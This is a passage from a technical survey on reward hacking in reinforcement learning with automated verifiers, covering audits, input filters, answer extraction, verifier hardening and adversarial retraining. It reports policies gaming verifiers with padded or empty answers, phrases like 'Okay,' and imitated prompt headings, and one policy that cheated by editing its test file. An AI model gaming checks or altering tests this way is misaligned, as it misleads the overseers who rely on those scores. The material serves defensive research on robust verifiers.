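They tested the measure on a task where a program can calculate the true quality of every answer. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, naming the features of the request that mattered. The program could check all 124,416 possible requests to determine exactly which features decided each case. The true score fell if an explanation left out a deciding feature or added an irrelevant one.

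They then damaged this perfect verifier in several ways and measured each version's selection error on prepared explanations of known quality, some complete, some partial and some padded. This measurement needed no policy. Afterwards they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, whose true score started at 0.731, against each version for 150 steps.

| Verifier | Selection error before training | True score after training | Effect on the policy |
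|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | Improved |
| One access rule missing | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875 and 0.840 | Improved about as much |
| Checks only that the named features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | Padded its explanations |
| Credits deciding features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padded its explanations |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | Got worse without padding |
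| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | Learned almost nothing |

The policy clearly exploited the verifier that checked only for sufficiency by padding its explanations. One explanation named eight features when three decided the case. This verifier gave the final policy an average score of 0.940, but the policy's true score was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because it gave every answer in a group the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps, which left the policy nothing to learn from on those steps.

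Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores answers above their true quality on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. They found that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage for a given selection error, and they advise developers to lean towards pessimism. This difference isn't visible in the final scores, where the pessimistic verifier that misread 15% of features did about as much harm as the optimistic one that ignored irrelevant features. The difference appears only after adjusting for steps with no update, which made up half of the optimistic verifier's run.

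The sizes of these effects differed in a second implementation. In all ten repeat runs, training against the sufficiency check still produced a lower true score than training with the perfect verifier, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. Selection error is thus better for comparing candidate verifiers than for forecasting how much a policy will lose. The more practical lesson is to include padded answers in the audit and check whether they score higher than concise ones. For essays or medical advice, where no program can measure true quality, a developer could pair good answers with deliberately spoiled versions.

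### Exploits missing from the list

An audit covers only the answers that someone thought to submit. An easy way to find more is to reword the ones that fool the verifier. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for phrases similar to the three English ones among their ten answers. GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K questions.

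Li, Wu and Liu used automated search to build sets of short, natural-looking strings. In 22 of 24 combinations of verifier and dataset, the verifier accepted at least one string from the set on more than 90% of the questions. Some sets contained hundreds of strings, which makes a high figure easier to reach than with ten. The strings worked much less well when added to a real but wrong solution. The Qwen and Gemma models then accepted at most 23%, so an audit should submit worthless text both alone and attached to real attempts.

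Liu and colleagues found a refusal citing an invented rule, which took hundreds of training steps to develop. Testing the verifier on short strings would not have revealed it. If the starting policy never writes anything like this refusal, the refusal's measured exposure is zero, however readily the verifier would accept it.

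## Rejecting and normalising answers before they are graded

Applying fixed rules to each answer before the verifier grades it is the easiest way to correct many of the weaknesses that an audit finds. A short program can reject every blank answer, including those the verifier would have accepted. But most of these rules also cause some correct answers to be marked wrong, and the policy learns to write whatever they let through.

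### Empty, cut-off and malformed answers

The simplest rule rejects empty answers. Li, Wu and Liu trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO ten times on MATH and ten times on GSM8K, with Qwen3-30B as the verifier. Over the 20 runs, the verifier rewarded 13,190 wrong answers, of which 11,594 (88%) were empty. Most of the empty answers came from a few runs. In one of these, the policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149, then shorter and shorter ones, and by step 170 it wrote nothing.

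Rejecting empty text would have removed those rewards without rejecting any correct answers. It might not have kept the runs from failing, because a policy often switches to another exploit when one is blocked. These policies had already found others. For example, more than 200 GSM8K answers imitated a system prompt, with text such as "You are a helpful assistant".

A slightly broader rule requires at least one letter or digit. It rejects "{" and the blank and punctuation-only answers that Zhao and colleagues tested, but not "Solution" or "Thought process:". It also rejects a few correct answers, such as the symbol for infinity or the empty set, so it needs a short list of exceptions.

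Cut-off answers are a separate danger. When Li, Wu and Liu used general-verifier as the reward instead, all five runs collapsed, and about half of each run's 8,000 answers were false acceptances. When a solution broke off before its answer, the verifier made up an answer in its own reasoning and accepted it. Huang and colleagues had seen no hacking when they used this verifier with a larger policy, so a weaker policy isn't always safer.

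The software that generates answers records whether the model stopped by itself or hit the length limit, so a program can detect cut-off answers exactly. How to handle them is less clear. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising them adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of the update helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, describe a simple way to leave an answer out, which they devised for answers on which two graders disagree. They replace its reward with the mean reward of the other answers in the group, which makes its advantage zero. In a group of eight with two right answers, four wrong ones and two cut off, the two treatments give these advantages:

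| | Right answers (two) | Wrong answers (four) | Cut-off answers (two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for cut-offs | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Exclusion of cut-offs | +1.63 | −0.82 | 0 |

Excluding cut-off answers gives the policy an incentive not to finish when it can't solve a question, because a cut-off answer then does better than a wrong one. Exclusion therefore suits faults that the policy didn't cause, such as a crash in the checker, and faults that stay rare.

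When the task has a fixed structure, a program can check much of the answer before any model reads it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents operate the apps on a simulated phone. Its verifier first checks that the agent used each tool the same number of times as in a stored solution. It then compares fields that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and passes only the free text to a language model. On 450 labelled runs, the verifier had a precision of 99% and a recall of 95%. The same language model had a precision of 53% and a recall of 83% when it judged everything by itself.

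The free text remained exploitable. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the verifier compared only the final message. The agent filled that message with more and more complicated code until the language model accepted it. In one task, the agent was supposed to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user, but its message contained a long run of template code and no name.

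They added a check on the style of the message, identical for every task, and the exploit stopped in their follow-up experiments. They don't report how many good messages the style check rejected, and a check like this would be a poor fit for tasks whose answers contain code. A language model performs the style check, so a policy could in principle fool it too, but a single message would have to fool both checks.

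### Extracting the final answer

Extracting the final answer and passing only that to the verifier keeps out openers, self-praise and persuasive working. A response consisting only of "Thought process:" has no final answer to extract, so a program can give it zero.

Extraction also helps against text that imitates the verifier's prompt. Li, Wu and Liu wrote ten answers that contained a fake heading for the reference answer, followed by a matching student answer. General-verifier wrongly accepted at least one of them on 32% of the MATH problems they tried, but on only 1% of the GSM8K problems. A program that passes only the contents of a box to the verifier would discard the fake headings unless the policy put them in the box.

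Correct answers risk being rejected when they appear where the checker doesn't expect them. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave four maths checkers correct answers in boxes, and their acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 75.1%. Some of the checkers were not designed to extract answers from boxes, so this isn't a defect. But if a prompt asked for boxed answers, a checker with the wrong setting would reject every correct one.

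Extraction can also damage an answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that lost the exponent when it read a boxed a². Such a checker could reject a right answer if it reads the reference correctly, or accept a wrong one if it damages the reference in the same way. The developers dropped this checker and another that sometimes stalled.

Policies adapt quickly to a required format, as the policy that learned to box its answers for Math-Verify did, so strict extraction does the most harm at the start of training. A looser search for answers without a box can reduce this early harm, but it must not be too loose. To measure accuracy, Li, Wu and Liu counted a solution as right if the reference appeared anywhere in it, which is good enough for a rough comparison. Used as a reward, the same rule would give the policy credit for listing every plausible number.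 A safer fallback accepts one value from the last sentence and gives zero if the policy offers several.

### Normalising notation, units and whitespace

After extraction, a program can convert the answer to a standard form so that trivial differences don't count. Xin measured how well existing checkers do this by rewriting 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection is therefore an error, and no labelling is needed. The table counts only the kinds of rewriting that each checker is supposed to handle.

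| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites on which it gave a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX notation | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
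| Math-Verify, set to plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows show the same library under different settings, which gave different results on half of the rewrites. Much of the loss is easy to prevent. If a cleaning step removed every whitespace and punctuation failure, Math-Verify's default setting would accept about 98.6% of the rewrites instead of 79.9%.

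Real policies don't produce these rewrites in equal numbers, so the figures aren't the false rejection rates a developer would see in training. About 40% of the correct answers were also synthetic, and excluding them narrowed the range to 57.5%–88.3%. The method is still worth copying because a developer can rewrite the references for their own training questions and find out in minutes which harmless changes the checker rejects.

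The second checker in the table failed differently from the others. It never rejected a right answer it judged, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. Many training programs would record a crash as zero reward. Sending those answers to another checker would recover them without making the comparison more lenient.

The order of steps also matters. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a grading procedure that parses each answer with Math-Verify and accepts it immediately if the resulting text matches the reference. Only the remaining answers go through Math-Verify's full comparison, which can go wrong on unusual formats and on questions with several answers.

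Normalisation can also make wrong answers look right. The second checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, which is why it accepts off-by-one answers once the reference reaches 10,000. That tolerance is reasonable for measurements, but counts and other whole-number answers need an exact match.

Normalising scientific answers can make different answers look the same. A program that deletes units treats 3 minutes as equal to 3 hours, so it should convert them to a common unit instead. One that ignores capitals can't distinguish CO (carbon monoxide) from Co (cobalt), and one that deletes all spaces turns 1 1/2 into 11/2.

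### Special tokens and suspicious words

Chat models use special tokens to mark where one speaker's turn ends and another's begins. If a policy's answer contains these tokens, the verifier may process the rest of the answer as part of its instructions. Removing these tokens causes almost no correct answers to be marked wrong, but how much it helps depends on the verifier.

Li, Wu and Liu tested this on their collection of short strings that make verifiers accept a wrong answer. They removed every string that contained a special token, a speaker's name, a heading such as "reference", or a verdict such as "yes", then measured how often at least one of the remaining strings worked.

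| Verifier | All strings | Suspicious strings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (based on Llama 3) | 30.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 94.5% |

Omni-Judge was vulnerable almost only to these artefacts. Qwen3-30B was also vulnerable to ordinary text. The single word "Okay," made it accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

The 1.4% is a best case, since no developer could use this filter in training. It bans words such as "answer" and "no", which appear in many valid solutions, and "no" may itself be the right answer. A usable version, which only strips special tokens and tidies whitespace, made almost no difference for Qwen3-30B (96% before, 97% after). Li, Wu and Liu don't report results for the usable version with Omni-Judge, where there was more room for improvement. Every pipeline should strip special tokens, but a verifier that accepts "Okay," needs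 to be retrained or replaced.

### Length limits

Policies trained with rubric graders tend to write longer answers. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with several graders and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Answers could reach about 4,000 characters.

| Grader used in training | Mean length (characters) | Answers that hit the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
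| None (before training) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |

The penalty halved the length of answers, and the score rose slightly. Part of that rise probably came from the test cutting long answers short. Results for the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b also suggest this. It scored 0.208 on this test, but the policies trained with the five graders all scored at least 0.296 on the full benchmark, which allowed answers eight times as long. The result therefore shows that most of the extra length was unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that shorter answers are better.

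GPT-4o mini graded this test and had also supplied the training reward, so a preference for length would have helped the longer answers. That makes the penalised policy's score more convincing. Training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) shortened answers about as much, to 1,629 characters, with a score of 0.295.

A length penalty can do harm if it applies to wrong answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, seven of them lose 0.1 for length, and the eighth is short enough to lose nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates this difference, and the short answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer would get. On hard questions the policy would then learn to write as little as possible and return to empty answers. Subtracting the penalty only from accepted answers avoids this, provided the penalty is small enough that a long right answer still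 scores higher than a wrong one.

A hard length limit is simpler and suits short-answer tasks, where it stops pages of gibberish or code. For advice and explanation, it also rejects thorough answers. The limit has to be in place from the start of training. A 4,000-character limit imposed at the end of the gpt-oss-120b run would have rejected 97% of the answers and left the model with nothing to learn from in most groups.

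### Rephrasing into a neutral style

Extraction doesn't work when the reward depends on the whole answer. In that case, another model can rewrite the answer in plain wording before the verifier scores it, which should remove any reward for style alone.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used rephrasing to find out what a policy had learned. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition maths with a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. Training raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472, which erased 43% of the gain.

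Rephrasing is only a partial defence. The policy's true accuracy on its training problems never rose above 4%, so most of the gain that survived rephrasing was undeserved too. The comparison also lacks a control, because Tiwari and colleagues didn't rephrase the untrained policy's solutions. In an earlier test, they rephrased ordinary solutions using a larger version of the same reward model, and the average reward changed by only 0.02.

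That earlier test would have misled anyone who used it as an audit. The reward model's scores appeared independent of style because nobody had yet trained a policy to find the style that raised them.

Rephrasing does not help when an answer has no content, because the rephrased answer has none either. With a different reward model, the policy collapsed onto the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and earned the full reward within 100 steps.

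The rewriter can also change the answer, either by correcting a mistake, so that a wrong solution earns reward, or by dropping a step that a correct solution needs. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this in their test data by using GPT-4o to check that the operations, results and conclusion were unchanged, and by reading every pair whose rewards differed by more than 0.5. These checks are practical for a test set, but applying them to every answer in a training run would take a lot of compute and reading time. The team didn't train a policy on rephrased answers, so there is no evidence yet of how a policy would respond.

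### Renaming the task's symbols

Some wrong answers pass because they fit the examples in the question, even though they don't generalise. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model must find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead answered that train0 goes east, which is true and passes a verifier that checks only the labels.

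The remedy is to test the same answer on a renamed copy of the puzzle, where train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule about red cars still works, but the statement about train0 fails. A correct rule doesn't depend on the names, so the check won't reject correct answers as long as the renaming leaves properties such as colour unchanged.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, changing only the verifier. The gap between the two kinds of score opened partway through training and kept growing when the reward came from the label check, but stayed close to zero when it came from the renamed puzzles. This is stronger evidence than most filters have, because it comes from training, but it covers only one family of logic puzzles. The check also needs an answer that a program can run on a new case. It could work for code, or for formulas, where a developer could substitute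 new numbers, but it wouldn't work for a diagnosis.

### How policies adapt to the rules

Adaptation is harmless when the policy can only get past a rule by giving a right answer in another form. The policy that answered in Chinese to avoid a rule against English was still solving the problems. Adaptation becomes dangerous when the verifier accepts worthless text, because some of that text can also satisfy the rule. For example, "Solution" passes a rule that requires at least one letter, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." passes one that requires at least five words.

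Banning a known trick also encourages models to disguise it. Some of the answers that Helff and colleagues collected from GPT-5 listed individual cars inside what looked like a general rule. Renaming caught these answers, but a ban on plain lists would have missed them. Requiring something that every right answer must have is therefore better than banning what past wrong answers contained.

### A rule list for a short-answer science task

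Suppose the question is how much heat it takes to warm 200 g of water by 20 °C, and the reference answer is 16.7 kJ. The policy is prompted to put its final answer, with a unit, in a box. The checks below run in order, and the first one that applies determines the result. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Check | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself doesn't parse as a quantity | A reference of "16.7 k" | Exclusion of the whole question |
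| The answer has no letter or digit | ":" | Zero reward |
| The answer hit the length limit before its final answer | Working that breaks off | Exclusion while under 5% of answers are cut off, otherwise zero |
| There is no box | "So it takes 16.7 kJ." | Regrading, using a single quantity from the last sentence; zero if there is none |
| The final answer gives several different values | "16.7 kJ or 20 kJ" | Zero reward |
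| The final answer exceeds 30 words | A block of code | Zero reward |
| The final answer has no number, in digits or words | "Okay," | Zero reward |
| The checker crashes or stalls | Unusual notation | Regrading by a second checker; exclusion if that fails too |
| The quantity parses and is within 1% of the reference | "16,744 J." or "4,000 cal" | Full reward |
| The quantity parses but is further away | "17.5 kJ" | Zero reward, with no second opinion |
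| The number doesn't parse | "sixteen point seven kilojoules" | Regrading by the learned verifier |

Before the numerical checks, the program strips special tokens, leading and trailing spaces and the final full stop, and converts units. The 1% tolerance allows for different values of water's heat capacity. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have rejected the correct answer 16,744 J. With Egashira and colleagues' 10% margin, policies learned to settle for answers that were close but wrong.

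This scheme sends the learned verifier very few answers, and each of them already contains a number. A hybrid that sends it everything the rules reject would let it accept "17.5 kJ", but here it never receives that answer. However, a mistake in the unit conversion becomes final, so the developer should test the conversion on rewritten references first.

When the answer is a word, such as the name of a mineral, the numerical checks don't apply. The program can still reject blank, cut-off and overlong answers, but "Okay," still goes to the learned verifier, as does nearly every other answer that doesn't match the reference.

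## Training the verifier to refuse worthless answers

Retraining a verifier can fix weaknesses that input rules can't, such as accepting "Okay," as a correct answer. Retraining means fine-tuning the verifier on worthless answers labelled as wrong, either once before the policy's training or repeatedly as the policy finds new exploits. The verifier may then learn to refuse only the kinds of worthless answer in its training data, or start refusing correct answers that resemble them.

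### Adding truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues used a simple recipe for the hardened verifiers that they call Master-RM:

1. They started with the 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues had used to train a verifier. Each example has a question, a reference answer, a model's answer, and a YES or NO verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
2. They drew 20,000 of these examples at random and had GPT-4o mini write a new step-by-step answer to each question.
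3. They kept only the first sentence of each new answer and labelled it NO. One such sentence begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average".
4. They checked that none of their ten contentless test answers appeared among these sentences.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on all 180,000 examples.

The fine-tuning minimises the usual cross-entropy loss,

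$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P_\theta(y \mid q, a^*, o)$$

where $q$ is the question, $a^*$ the reference answer, $o$ the answer under judgement and $y$ the correct verdict. A verifier that gives a truncated answer a 90% chance of YES adds 2.3 to the loss, while one that gives it a 1% chance adds only 0.01.

Su and colleagues' verifier has the same 7-billion-parameter base model but lacks the truncated answers, so it makes a good comparison.

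| | Base model | With 160,000 graded examples | With 20,000 truncated answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average false acceptance of the ten answers | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest rate for one answer on one dataset | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Agreement with human graders (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 89.1% | 95.0% | 94.5% |

Training on the ordinary graded examples removed most of the false acceptances. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the rest, including those of blank and punctuation-only answers, which look nothing like the truncated ones. This addition had almost no effect on how often the verifier agreed with people on 500 answers.

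Developers who copy this recipe should check the automatic labels, because the first sentence of an answer to an easy question may already state the result. Labelling that sentence NO would teach the verifier to reject a correct answer. Comparing each truncated answer with the reference would catch many of these cases.

All of these tests used fixed answers, not a training run. Li, Wu and Liu later tested the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM on their own collection of short strings. It accepted at least one of them on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. Su and colleagues' verifier did about as badly, at 2% to 11%, so the truncated answers gave little extra protection against exploits unlike those Zhao and colleagues had in mind.

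### Hardened verifiers in training runs

Li, Wu and Liu also hardened verifiers and used one as a reward. They fine-tuned each verifier on 10,000 examples, half of which were right answers in untidy formats. The other half were wrong answers, which included strings known to fool verifiers, such strings placed inside plausible working, and realistic mistakes. Before hardening, Qwen3-30B accepted at least one string found with other model families on 98.3% of questions. After hardening, it did so on 0.4%.

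They then repeated their 20 GRPO runs with the half-billion-parameter policy, this time using the hardened Qwen3-30B as the verifier. They counted a run as collapsed if the verifier rewarded at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

| | Original verifier | Hardened verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs on MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs on GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers rewarded per MATH run (mean) | 655 | 42 |
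| Share of MATH rewards that went to right answers | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Share of MATH answers that were right | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| MATH runs that ended with answers under 30 words on average | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

This is good evidence that hardening before training can prevent collapse during it. Across both datasets, rewards for empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74. However, two of the hardened MATH runs still drifted into very short answers, so not every run was healthy even though none collapsed.

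The policy was also very small. When Li, Wu and Liu trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the original verifier, its three runs on MATH had between 96 and 191 false acceptances. None would have counted as a collapse, so hardening the verifier may help less when the policy can solve more of the problems.

### Variety in the wrong examples

For the Llama-based verifier Omni-Judge, the choice of wrong examples mattered far more than their number. Li, Wu and Liu sorted their strings into nine kinds by form, hardened Omni-Judge with different selections of them, and tested each version on 572 strings from other model families. Before hardening, Omni-Judge accepted at least one of the 572 strings on 30.4% of questions.

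| Strings used in hardening | Questions with a test string accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each of a different kind | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine kinds | 4.0% | 100% |
| The 10 that had worked on the most questions | 98.2% | 100% |
| 50, mostly of two kinds | 99.9% | 100% |
| All 265, sampled as they came | 32.3% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each kind | 10.0% | 100% |

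Two of these selections made Omni-Judge much easier to fool than it was without hardening. A developer who collected the most successful exploits would have chosen one of these two selections. Hardening with the selection of five strings gave the verifier its lowest false acceptance rate, but it then rejected about one in six correct answers.

Each selection of 5 to 50 strings had only one fine-tuning run, so chance may explain some of the differences. Variety made almost no difference for two Qwen-based verifiers, whose training strings were already more evenly mixed. There is also no evidence from reinforcement learning that variety matters. When Li, Wu and Liu used Omni-Judge as a reward, their small policy never found the verifier's weaknesses, even without hardening.

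Some new exploits still worked. When tested on 3,954 newly collected strings, the Omni-Judge version trained with equal weights accepted at least one string on 12.3% of questions, compared with 31% for the version trained without reweighting.

With a scalar reward model, the developer can sometimes skip fine-tuning. Such a model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features, $w \cdot h$. *HARVE* (2026) compares good answers with exploitative ones, finds the directions in feature space that separate them, and removes the part of $w$ that lies along those directions. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, the new weights are

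$$w' = w - UU^\top w$$

Across eight reward models, this edit raised the rate at which the model preferred the good answer by 21.1 points and beat the better of the fine-tuning baselines by 13.7 points. It needs only a few labelled pairs, but it also deletes any legitimate information that lies along the same directions. It doesn't apply directly to a verifier that writes its verdict.

### Rounds of attack and repair

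A fixed list of bad examples goes out of date once the verifier changes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a separate policy to attack each new version of a scalar reward model. Let $R_1$ be the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from a second reward model. The attacking policy's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

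where $T$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the same question, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second model, and $C$ is a constant that makes the lower case always worse. The policy earns most by writing answers that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

They kept only the answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly and paired each with a good ordinary answer. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. They suspect this was because the attacks were too similar. That fits the results for Omni-Judge.

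The attacks found different weaknesses in different models. One large reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges preferred the ordinary answer in 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model.

Policies trained with the hardened reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best scores were only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that performance declined later. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

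The procedure needs no new human labels because it uses the second reward model to identify bad answers. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a larger model supplied the true score. Disagreement between the two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality on the attacking policy's answers, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Only strong disagreement is therefore usable as a label for bad answers. The procedure misses bad answers that both models score highly.

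### Updating the verifier alongside the policy

The attacking policy may not find the exploits that the real policy would. Another approach is to keep retraining the verifier during the run, using the real policy's answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier for maths, which took the question, the reference answer and the whole response as input.

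Each training step had two parts. The policy first learned from the verifier's scores through GRPO. Then, for each question, a program picked one of the policy's answers that fixed rules accepted, and an assistant model rewrote it so that it ended in a wrong result. The rules had to reject the rewritten answer before it could count as a negative example. The verifier's update minimised

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(o_{\text{pos}}) - R(o_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

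which pushes the score of the right answer above that of the wrong one ($\sigma$ is the logistic function). Questions without a usable pair contributed nothing to the update.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average of five maths benchmarks | Llama-3.2-1B, same average |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rules alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen verifier | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Verifier updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

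The frozen verifier's collapse, which began around step 120 with Qwen, weakens the case for discriminative verifiers. Like xVerify, this verifier had a reference answer, yet both policies trained with it ended far below where they had started. It scored every response, while xVerify judged only those the rules had rejected, and this may partly explain the difference.

The frozen verifier scored 89.4% on the maths part of VerifyBench and the updated one stayed near 89.7% throughout its run, so accuracy on a fixed test set would not have predicted the result.

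Why the updates helped is unclear, because the negative examples were altered right answers and the verifier never saw the policy's actual exploits labelled as wrong. Hong and colleagues argue that the verifier's decision boundary adapts as the policy changes. Constant small changes to the verifier may also make any one exploit too unreliable for the policy to learn, as happened when Egashira and colleagues' "python" exploit worked only half the time.

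The method takes its trusted labels from the rules. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers that the rules accepted were right, but the rules accepted only 63% of all right answers. The updates can still work despite the missed answers because they need only one reliable positive example per question. However, using the rules alone worked almost as well (within about half a point), and this version of the method has no source of labels where no such rules exist.

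In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested how much the source of the labels matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 400 steps to write Python, using a deliberately simple reward model based on surface features of the code. In two of the runs, they refitted the reward model every 25 steps on 10% of the recent answers.

| Reward | Reward from the model, end of run | Reward from real tests, end of run |
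|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Refitted on labels from a language model | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Refitted on labels from real tests | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Real tests on every answer | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Refitting recovered much of the loss even though the language model's labels were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real tests on a tenth of the answers worked better. Each row is from a single run, and a stronger reward model might have needed less refitting.

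Reddy M and Karmakar also tried putting a record of a language-model verifier's past mistakes in its prompt, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. The verifier's average error rose from 0.35 to 0.40, while a small model fitted to the same kind of outcomes reduced it to 0.15.

The experiments produced no firm rule for which answers to label. In a toy programming task, 150 labels on the answers that the verifier currently ranked highest helped more than 1,500 on random answers. That advantage disappeared on real code. A developer with a limited budget could label some of each, though a half-and-half mixture did no better than top-ranked answers alone when tested.

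### Using demonstrations as the trusted source

Sometimes a developer has good examples of finished work but no reliable way to label new answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, the discriminator, to tell these demonstrations from the policy's answers. Their method, VARL, retrains the discriminator throughout the run and multiplies its output by the ordinary verdict:

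$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{accepted}\} \times D$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that the answer is a demonstration. A perfectly trained discriminator would output

$$D^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

where $\rho$ is how often demonstrations look like this answer and $\pi$ is how often the policy's answers do. An exploit therefore loses value as it becomes more common.

They tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which the policy returned its solution and the file of tests used to check it, so it could cheat by changing the tests. With the ordinary reward, it cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it cheated in 1% of cases, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then almost disappeared as the discriminator learned to recognise it.

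Suppose 10% of the demonstrations cheat and 96% of the policy's accepted answers do. The formula then gives a cheating answer a score of 0.10 / 1.06, or about 0.09, and an honest one 0.90 / 0.94, or about 0.96. This strong advantage for honest answers disappears once the policy cheats as often as the demonstrations, so the formula alone doesn't explain how the cheating rate fell as low as 1%.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations in this experiment, while humans wrote those in the other two, on bug fixing and story writing. The o4-mini demonstrations included 10% that cheated, so VARL tolerates some bad examples, but it assumes that good behaviour is much more common in the demonstrations than in an exploiting policy.

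The discriminator can also learn the wrong difference. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier, but Damani and colleagues say instability remains a main difficulty. In reasoning tasks, a correct but original solution may also earn little reward because it looks unlike any demonstration.

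### When the verifier refuses too much

A verifier can pass every test made up only of worthless answers by refusing nearly everything. If the wrong examples in its fine-tuning data are short and the right ones are long, it may learn that short answers are wrong, and a correct "7" or "yes" would then go unrewarded. The training data should therefore include right answers that share the features of the exploits, such as very short answers and sound solutions that begin "Let's solve this problem step by step."

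Testing these right answers in only one format can hide the damage. Omni-Judge's 100% acceptance rates came from right answers in the same untidy formats that Li, Wu and Liu had used for fine-tuning, so the rates don't show that it would accept a policy's free-form solutions as often.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off for program verifiers in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They had models repair the test programs for 102 terminal tasks. Their system could require three checks before accepting a repair: a review of the change, a replay of known good solutions, and a fresh attempt at the task by a model that hadn't seen the verifier's code. They then tested how often Claude Opus 5 could solve each task honestly, and how often it could cheat when it had access to the verifier's code.

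| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Cheating attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| One repair, without the checks | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| One repair, with the checks | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attack and repair, with the checks | 91.2% | 63.1% |

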